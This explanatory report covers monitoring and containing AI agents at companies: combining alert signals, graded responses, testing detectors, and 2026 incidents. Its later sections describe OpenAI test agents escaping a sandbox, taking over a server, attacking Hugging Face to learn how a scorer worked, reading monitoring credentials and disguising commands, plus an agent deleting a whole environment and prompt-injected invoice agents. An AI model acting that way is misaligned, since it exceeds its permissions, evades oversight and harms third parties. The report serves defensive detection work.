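Independence means that harmless sessions with an export are no more likely than other harmless sessions to involve a new tool, and that the same is true among harmful sessions. In practice, an unfamiliar job often causes both signals. An agent that prepares the annual accounts for the first time may export a lot of data and need a new tool.

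Suppose a new tool appears in 10% of harmless sessions with a bulk export, instead of 0.5%, and still appears in 25% of harmful ones. Once the team knows about the export, the new tool's ratio is 25 / 10, or 2.5.

| Result | If independent | If the signals share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day from export and new tool | 0.5 | 10 |
| Probability of harm, export and new tool | 2.9% | 0.15% |
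| With untrusted input as well | 8.3% | 0.45% |
| With an address found only in the email as well | 47% | 4.3% |

If the team assumed that all four signals were independent, it would stop the agent, which would be a mistake. The ratio of 3 for untrusted input is safer to multiply by the export's ratio, because the percentages behind the 3 are already for sessions with an export.

Nearly all sessions are harmless, so the team can use its own logs to estimate how often harmless sessions contain both signals. Independence predicts about 14 sessions with both over 28 days. If the logs show 280, the team should use the measured rate for the pair. It will rarely have enough harmful sessions to measure their rate too, and dependence among those sessions can make the pair stronger evidence of harm. For example, if thieves who export data usually delete the evidence afterwards, 25% is too low an estimate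 of how often harmful sessions contain both signals.

Some signals are nearly duplicates. An alert for the number of rows sent and another for the number of bytes could each have a ratio of 60, but multiplying them to get 3,600 would count the same export twice. The team should use only the better of the two.

### Four ways to combine signals

A fixed sequence rule, such as the ordering rule for exports, is the easiest to understand, but it treats a session that meets two of its three conditions like one that meets none.

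Weighted scores are more flexible. Each signal adds points, and an alert fires when the total passes a threshold. The points have a clear meaning if they are logarithms of the likelihood ratios, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. In base 10, a bulk export adds 1.8 points, a new tool 1.7 and untrusted input 0.5. The total of 4.0 is enough to start an investigation, which needs 2, but not to stop the agent, which needs 4.3. Points chosen by judgement can still rank alerts, but a total of 80 out of 100 then has no fixed relation to the chance of harm.

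Scores can also accumulate for each identity, so that an export split over several sessions adds up. *Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes such a score for human users, which combines signals that several products raise in the same period. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tests a version with a published formula. If an identity has risk *r* and a new signal has weight *w*, both between 0 and 1, then

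new risk = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Two signals, each with a weight of 0.5, produce a risk of 0.75. The risk halves every six hours, and an alert normally requires a risk of 0.7. To stop common signals from dominating, the preferred version calculates each signal's weight by dividing its score by 1 + *f* / 10, where *f* is the number of times a day that its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day but only 0.07 if it fires 100 times.

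Those settings would not suit the example company. Bulk exports raise about 100 alerts a day there and new tools about 50, so if both scored 0.8, their combined risk would be only 0.2 and there would be no alert. The formula accounts for how common a signal is, but not for how much more common it is in harmful sessions.

Busy agents cause a different problem, because false alerts from unrelated sessions accumulate. With 50 sessions a day each, about 40% of the company's agents would have at least one false export alert a day, and about 22% would have a false alert for a new tool. If the alerts were independent, about 18 agents a day would have both, but only one session every two days would contain both. The team should therefore combine signals from different sessions only when something connects them, such as a saved note or the same recipient.

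The fourth method has a language model read the flagged session. The model can consider whether the clerk's request explains the export, which a row count cannot show. Its verdict is another signal with its own ratio. LumiMAS's review step removed about 60% of false alarms. If such a step kept 90% of the true alerts, its ratio would be 90 / 40, or about 2.3, lower than the ratio for untrusted input. The reviewing model also reads any planted instruction that the agent read, so it should not be able to close an alert that already has a high score.

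### Results from a simulated company

*Dynamic Reasoning* also measured how much combining signals helps. Its author simulated a technology company with 200 people and 23 software services, then added 26 types of attack. The main results are averages over ten simulated periods. None of the monitored identities was an AI agent, but the services, like agents, have credentials and work without supervision.

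The last column of the table is the most useful for comparing the methods. It shows the share of attacks each method would detect if analysts read its alerts from the highest score down and stopped after ten false alerts a day.

| Method | False positives a day | Attacks detected | Detected within 10 false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual order of events | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
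| Combined signals, simple formula | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Combined signals, common ones discounted | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Written rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Those rules and baselines combined, common signals discounted | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Same, with risk shared between linked identities | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Baselines alone detected more than half of the attacks, but produced so many false alarms that a team with limited time would have found 7% of the attacks. The combined versions also use written rules, so not all of the improvement comes from combining signals. Two versions differ only in how they weight their signals, so they give a cleaner comparison. Discounting common signals cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day with no loss of detections. Simply adding up the scores did worst, finding 2% of attacks in the same limited time.

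Well-maintained rules (52%) did better than the discounted combination of untuned signals (49%). A company that has never written exceptions for its monthly exports might therefore gain more from writing them first.

The last row adds links between identities. A signal about one identity, such as a person, passes 40% of its weight to identities that appear with it in the logs, such as the person's laptop. An agent could be linked to the clerk it works for and the supplier database. The links helped mostly with attacks that crossed several systems, raising the share detected within the limit from 62% to 81%. For attacks confined to one system, the share rose only from 63% to 66%. The drawback is that one attack then raises repetitive alerts about everything it touches.

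The study grouped each identity's alerts by day and had the team read only the ten highest-scoring groups. The team found 46% of attacks when the combined version linked identities, 21% when it did not, and 25% with the written rules.

These methods would probably perform worse in a real company. The simulation recorded every system completely and contained about 35 attacks a day, whereas the example company has one harmful session every ten days. At that rate, a method with a 63% detection rate and ten false alarms a day would have a precision of about 0.6%. With ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic, one combined method detected 32% of attacks within the limit, down from 62%. When the author added ten types of attack after tuning the rules, the best combination detected 97% of the familiar types but only 30% of the new ones.

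Real sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory include a staged attack. With false positives limited to 100 a day, the tested methods detected the attackers' activity in these records only once. The records come from a single kind of log, so the methods had few signals to combine.

The combined scores also aren't probabilities. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The discounted combination scored 0.24, and the version with tuned rules and linked identities scored 0.10. A risk of 0.8 can place an alert near the top of the queue, but the team shouldn't compare it with the 16.7% threshold for stopping an agent.

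### What the analyst checks

In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, security executive Jon Baker advises looking at what happened before and after a suspicious access, and at whether the operation makes sense for the agent's role. The analyst could work through four checks for the invoice agent that sent the supplier list and deleted an email.

1. **Task.** The clerk asked about payments to one supplier, which explains neither a file on 3,000 suppliers nor the deletion. The analyst can ask the clerk, but not through the agent, and should remember that the clerk may be the person misusing it.
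2. **Inputs.** The agent deleted the email from the mailbox, so the analyst reads the copy in the log and finds a hidden instruction to send the list to an "auditor". If there were no such text, the next place to look would be the agent's saved notes.
3. **Permissions.** The analyst lists what else the agent can read, change or send, and whose credentials it uses. This shows how much damage is still possible and which other records to examine.
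4. **Peer agents.** The other 39 invoice agents may have received the same email, so the analyst searches all their logs for the text and for the auditor's address. If every copy had changed its behaviour straight after a release, the release would be the more likely cause.

The first two checks usually point to one of the four causes of harm, and each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy | What would not be enough |
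|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the agent | An ambiguous request and no outside instruction | Correct the instructions of every copy | New credentials |
| Prompt injection | Planted text that matches the action | Remove the text and any notes based on it, then check other agents that read it | Restarting the agent with the same notes |
| Stolen credentials | Activity with no matching session | Revoke and replace the credentials | Stopping the agent |
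| Misuse by a person | The person's own instruction | Restrict that person's access and keep the records | Replacing the agent |

### Graded steps

The team can take a milder step than stopping the agent. A milder step costs less if the agent turns out to be harmless, so it is justified at a lower probability under the threshold formula. As before, the table uses $50,000 as the loss each step would avert. The costs of the new steps are also invented.

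| Step | Cost if the agent is harmless | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | $50 | 0.1% |
| Hold one transfer | $200 | 0.4% |
| Leave the agent able to read but not to send, change or delete | $2,000 | 3.8% |
| Stop the agent | $10,000 | 16.7% |
| Revoke and replace its credentials | $15,000 | 23% |

At 8.3%, the team could hold the supplier list and make the agent read-only while the analyst works. If the signals share a cause, the figure drops to 0.45%, and the team could justify only the hold.

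The loss that a step averts depends on what the team has already done. If holding the file prevents the $50,000 loss, stopping the agent averts only the loss from whatever it might do next. If that loss is $5,000, the threshold for stopping the agent rises from 16.7% to 67%. If credentials have been stolen, the milder steps may avert nothing, because the thief can use the credentials without the agent. The team should then revoke them without trying the milder steps first. It should copy the agent's notes and session records before any step that might erase them.

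Microsoft is building graded steps of this kind into its products. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes controls announced in October that can block an agent from making changes but let it keep read access, narrow the data it can reach, restrict its network connections or require a person's approval. At the highest risk, they can isolate or stop the agent. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and tries to do something unrelated to its task. It then loses permission to approve expenses but can still review them.

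The restrictions can apply to the agent while the employee it works for keeps their own access. This works only if the agent has its own identity and doesn't sign in as the employee.

### The options in Entra

In Microsoft Entra, an administrator who opens an agent's risk report has four options, which Microsoft describes in documentation from May 2026.

| Option | When to use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
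| Confirm compromise | An investigation has confirmed the problem | Sets the agent's risk to high and triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents |
| Confirm safe | The alert was a false positive | Removes the risk and tells the software to avoid flagging similar activity |
| Dismiss risk | The risk has passed, or the alert was correct but the activity was harmless | Closes the risk, but the software continues to flag similar activity |
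| Disable | The agent must not sign in again | Blocks all its sign-ins to Entra and connected applications |

Confirming a compromise blocks the agent only if someone has already set up a policy to block compromised agents. A team that discovers during an incident that it has no such policy would have to disable the agent instead.

"Confirm safe" and "dismiss risk" are easy to mix up. Suppose Entra flags an invoice agent for opening the payroll system, and the analyst finds that a manager approved the access for one day. Dismissing the risk is the better choice here, because confirming the agent as safe may stop Entra from flagging it the next time it opens payroll without approval.

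The four options apply to the agent's identity, so none of them can hold an individual transfer. The milder steps have to come from other software, such as a tool gateway. "Disable" prevents new sign-ins, and the team should test whether it also ends open sessions.

Entra's alerts may also come too late to prevent harm, since all six of its detections for agents still ran offline in May 2026. Microsoft has since introduced a separate assessment called Dynamic Agent Risk, which combines signals from identities, data, devices and networks with the agent's own activity. In November, it moved the assessment to preview and made it visible in Entra (Microsoft, 2026). The score updates as the agent works, but can include findings that arrive late. It is unclear whether the six older detections still run offline. A customer could find out by having a test agent request a resource it isn't allowed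 to open and timing the alert.

### Should software act without a person?

The case for automatic containment is speed, since an analyst who needs 30 minutes to investigate can't stop an export as quick as the one from Cloudflare. Carignan (2026), in *When Guardrails Break*, argues that agents can expose data or change records before anyone can intervene, and that the damage needs stopping whatever caused it. Microsoft (2026) reports that a phishing campaign a year earlier took about 14 days, while comparable recent activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Those attacks were by outsiders against people, so they support the general point about speed but don't establish how fast a misbehaving agent does harm. Microsoft and Carignan's employer both sell automated security products.

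The argument against responding automatically is that it can interrupt work. Carignan accepts that a bad automatic response can stop a critical process or do more damage than the original incident. An agent stopped halfway through a task may also leave the accounts showing a payment that it never sent. She proposes interrupting only the particular action, for example by blocking one connection or transfer, and letting the rest of the agent's work continue.

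*Dynamic Reasoning* compared human review with automated response in its simulation. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and needed 76 reviews a day. When software acted on a language model's verdicts, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day, but the company contained only 17 attacks. The software took 16 actions a day, two of which affected harmless activity.

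A mistake rate of one in eight looks tolerable in a simulation full of attacks but can be too expensive where attacks are rare. At the example company, the expected loss from harmful sessions is only $5,000 a day (0.1 × $50,000). Wrongly stopping two agents a day at $10,000 each would cost $20,000, four times as much as all the harm the software could prevent. Wrongly holding two transfers a day instead would cost $400, which the software would recover by preventing 8% of the expected loss.

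The actions best suited to automation are therefore those that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as holding an export to a new recipient. A person should normally approve stopping an agent or revoking its credentials. Similarly, Microsoft's new security platform can start automated responses under conditions the customer sets, but staff must approve high-impact actions, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*.

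Automatic stopping also gives outsiders a way to disrupt the company. If one suspicious email were enough to stop an invoice agent, somebody could stop all 40 by emailing each of them. The company could let the software stop, say, three agents an hour and require it to call a person before stopping more. In a real attack on all 40, this would leave 37 running, so the software should keep holding their exports until someone answers the call.

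## Testing the detectors, and what recent incidents show

Before a company lets a detector hold exports or stop agents, it needs to know how many harmful sessions the detector catches and how much harmless work it interrupts. The security team has to test the detector on the company's own agents to find out, because published benchmarks describe other companies' agents.

### A silent run on past weeks

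In a silent run, the detector processes real sessions and records the alerts it would have raised, but it doesn't send them to anyone or stop any agent. The example company can start with its logs from the past four weeks, which cover 280,000 sessions. If the detector flags 2,800 of them, the team can expect about 100 alerts a day. Analysts should read a random sample of these alerts. If a third of the sample was triggered by one monthly report, the team can write an exception for it.

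In a test, the detector may use only what the company knew at the time of each session. Suppose the invoice agent sent a file to a new address on 10 September, and a clerk added that address to the supplier database two days later. If the test uses today's database, the detector will treat the address as familiar, and the test won't count the false alarm it would have raised on 10 September.

The four weeks should include a month-end and at least one release, since both cause bursts of alerts. The team should then run the detector silently on live sessions for another week or two to find faults that don't show up in old logs, such as entries that arrive an hour late.

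### Staged harmful sessions

A silent run gives almost no information about the detection rate. If there is one harmful session every ten days, four weeks contain about three, and nobody knows which they are, so the team has to stage harmful sessions. It can give a test copy of the invoice agent a list of invented suppliers, send the copy an email with a planted instruction, and mix the resulting log with the real ones. It also needs to stage sessions for the other causes of harm, such as a clerk requesting the full list or somebody using the agent's key from another machine.

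Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, asks in ITPro whether a company would notice if a developer left a coding agent on a long task and the agent started to hack Hugging Face. The team could also stage this case against a server the company owns.

Staged sessions are often too easy to detect. If they all use the same test account, a detector that learns from examples may learn to flag the account instead of the leak. A hundred versions of one email still test only one attack. In the simulation study described earlier, detection fell sharply for attack types added after tuning. Someone who did not tune the detector should therefore design the final set of staged sessions.

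Using more staged sessions gives a more precise result. If the detector catches 12 out of 20, its true detection rate for such sessions could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. If it catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%.

The team should also record when each alert fires. If a detector catches 60% of leaks but always after the file has gone, it can't stop the transfers, though it can still help investigators.

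### Later weeks held out

The team should set its thresholds on one period and measure the results on a later one, because in daily use the detector always runs on work that came after its tuning. With 12 weeks of logs, it could tune on the first eight and test on the last four. Dividing the sessions at random is simpler but makes the detector look better than it is, because sessions from the same release and the same job end up in both the tuning and test sets. A random split can also hide the effect of a change in users' tasks. Such a change greatly raised Agent-Sentry's false-positive rate.

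The team can use the last four weeks for only one test. If it adjusts a threshold after seeing the result and tests again on the same weeks, it is tuning on them and needs newer weeks for the next test.

### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

Accuracy is the share of all sessions that a detector classifies correctly. When one session in 100,000 is harmful, a program that never raises an alert is 99.999% accurate, even though it misses every harmful session. The bulk-export alert scores lower, at about 99%, because it wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions.

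The F1 score doesn't count harmless sessions that raise no alert, so it avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on how many harmful sessions the test contains. The table compares two invented detectors. The balanced test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, and the analysts can read 32 alerts a day, which they take in random order.

| Result | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
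| Detection rate | 95% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| F1 on the balanced test | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| False alerts a day at the example company | 500 | 10 |
| F1 at the example company | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Harmful sessions that analysts would find | 6% | 60% |

Detector A scores much higher on the balanced test, but analysts would find ten times as many harmful sessions with detector B. Published tests, including the one for TraceAegis, often resemble the balanced test more than the conditions in a working company.

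A more useful result is the detection rate at a fixed number of false alerts a day, which the team chooses based on how much time its analysts have. At ten a day, the four held-out weeks allow 280 false alerts. The team ranks the harmless sessions from highest to lowest score, sets the threshold just below the 280th, and counts the staged sessions above it. It should report the worst day's count of false alerts alongside the average, because all 280 could fall on a single release day and still average ten a day.

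Finally, the team can test the response to alerts by staging a leak on a Saturday evening without warning the staff on call, then measuring how long someone takes to read the alert and stop the agent. In the best-documented incident of 2026, alerts fired and people investigated them, but the agents kept running.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents exploited flaws in this server to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face.

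OpenAI had several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan for open network connections | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
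| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server under heavy agent activity | Staff found that agents had taken over the server, then rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related requests | Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |

Given these dates, the remark quoted earlier from ITPro, that OpenAI had all the logs but caught nothing, needs qualifying. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more accurate because it describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI doesn't explain why its staff let the test continue on 27 June. One possible reason is that a port sweep looks like ordinary work for an agent whose task is to hack something, though it wouldn't for an agent that handles invoices.

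The repair in early July dealt with the server's known flaws and the credentials that the agents had misused, but not with the agents' behaviour. The agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

Agents did more damage even after the alert that finally stopped the tests. Less than three hours after it fired on 19 July, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only the next day. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

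### How Hugging Face noticed

By OpenAI's account, the agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action in the campaign came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, about 58 hours later. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* also says the agents were inside the network for about two and a half days. Someone must have noticed them sooner than that, but the published dates don't show how much sooner.

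Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to anomaly detection. A language model sorts the company's security signals, and a combination of several signals revealed the break-in. The company published a fuller timeline on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or put them together during the attack.

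The two accounts are compatible if the signals were combined only at the end. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests the weekend contributed to the delay, though the company doesn't say so. A team that combines signals should therefore test how long the combination takes to fire, as well as whether it fires.

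During the investigation, Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process attack commands. It had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. A team that relies on a language model to review alerts should check in advance that the model will process real attack material.

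### The incidents compared

Two other cases from 2026 are harder to assess. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro reports that the agent was doing research at the time and that the case became public in September. In the other case, Anthropic's models breached three organisations during evaluations.

The table splits the events at OpenAI into two incidents. "Reported" marks activity that the companies describe, and "inference" marks signals that were probably present. A dash marks a detail missing from ITPro's article.

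| Incident | First harmful action | Who noticed | Sign | Delay | Signals present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | Agents gained administrator access, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool and staff | Port sweep, then server failure | Next day for the sweep, nine days for the takeover | Reported: new accounts, new plug-ins. Inference: first use of tools |
| Second escape at OpenAI | Agents reached the internet, 8 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related requests | 11.5 days | Reported: outside websites. Inference: new destinations, unfamiliar resources |
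| Break-in at Hugging Face | A server gave agents its secrets, 11 July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection | Several signals together | At most 58 hours | Reported: stolen credentials, private data sent out, weekend activity. Inference: new destinations, change of pace |
| Australian Medicare portal | An agent gained access, June | – | – | –; public after two to four months | Inference: unfamiliar resource |
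| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Models gained access during evaluations | – | – | – | Inference: new destinations, unfamiliar resources |

At OpenAI, the alerts that led to action came from ordinary infrastructure monitoring, for problems such as a failed server. None was triggered by a data export, an agent's first use of a tool or the time of day. A company that monitors its agents' tool calls should therefore keep its infrastructure monitoring running too.

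Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour in the attack by analysing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent at least once ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, so the two reports may describe different records.

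The researchers also disagreed with Hugging Face about the motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face had recovered were not enough to establish why the agents had acted.

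### Claims made in hindsight

OpenAI says the system that now monitors its agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so it is not an independent test of the system. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because OpenAI's report and its response to the incident were outside the scope of their investigation.

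Elastic, which sells security software, makes a similar argument for written rules. It matches each stage of the break-in to detection rules that its customers can already switch on. The existence of these rules doesn't show that their alerts would have stood out from the day's other alerts. According to noze, Hugging Face had the signals but didn't connect them.

An earlier alert would also have needed a stronger response than the one on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who are paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This could prevent another decision like the one in June, but it makes each unresolved false alarm more disruptive.

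### What the cases say about business agents

Most of these incidents happened in laboratory tests or training, with very capable models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and it ran without the safeguards that customers get. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial products made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less frequent.

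The base rate was also far higher than a company should expect. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, and about 1,200 of them, more than 1%, used the message board. The example company's rate of 1 in 100,000 is over a thousand times lower, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of its alerts.

A business leak may also involve far fewer actions. The break-in at Hugging Face involved thousands over several days, while the supplier leak is one query and one file. Detecting the break-in would be weak evidence that a detector could catch the leak.

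One finding may carry over. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other tasks. In ITPro, Korman similarly warns that the risk from business agents rises when someone sets a hard, long-running task and leaves the agent unattended. A session that keeps failing, or runs far longer than usual, could be a useful signal. The team would have to test it, because harmless sessions also fail and run long.

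*Signals in the Noise* describes a case closer to everyday business use. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that had a routine fix to make decided to delete and rebuild the whole environment, causing a 13-hour outage. According to the study, no standard security alarm fired. An alert for a first deletion might have fired, but too late to prevent the outage.

The table also omits incidents that nobody noticed. OpenAI found the takeover of its package server because heavy activity had brought the server down, and a single quiet agent might have gone undiscovered. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the table without knowing how many incidents went unnoticed. The true average delay before discovery is probably longer than the average for known cases, because a breach that nobody has found has no recorded delay.

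### Written patterns or anomaly detection

*Signals in the Noise* came out in June, a few weeks before the break-in, and draws on 14 interviews. Its two main views on anomaly detection come from different people. A security engineer preferred written patterns, or curated signatures, and said of years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that".

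The case for anomaly detection comes from a security practitioner, a threat modelling researcher and an AI safety researcher. The AI safety researcher called it the best available way to detect threats that nobody has seen before. All three acknowledged that they had no data on a real attack by an autonomous agent.

The study questions timing as a main sign and gives more weight to what an agent produces. It suggests looking for agents that do far more than the task requires, or that apply great skill to a trivial goal. The July break-in fits both descriptions, because about 700 agents attacked a company to improve their scores on a test. But the study doesn't measure how often harmless agents show the same signs, as when a coding agent rewrites an entire file to fix one line.

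The July incidents offer some support for each method. A port sweep is a well-known pattern, and the alert for it fired 22 days before the one for unusual identity-related requests. Hugging Face, however, says it discovered its incident through anomaly detection. Either method may miss an agent or attacker that keeps within normal patterns.

A company can compare the two detectors on its own agents by allowing each ten false alerts a day over the same held-out weeks. The test would also include staged sessions that match none of the written patterns.
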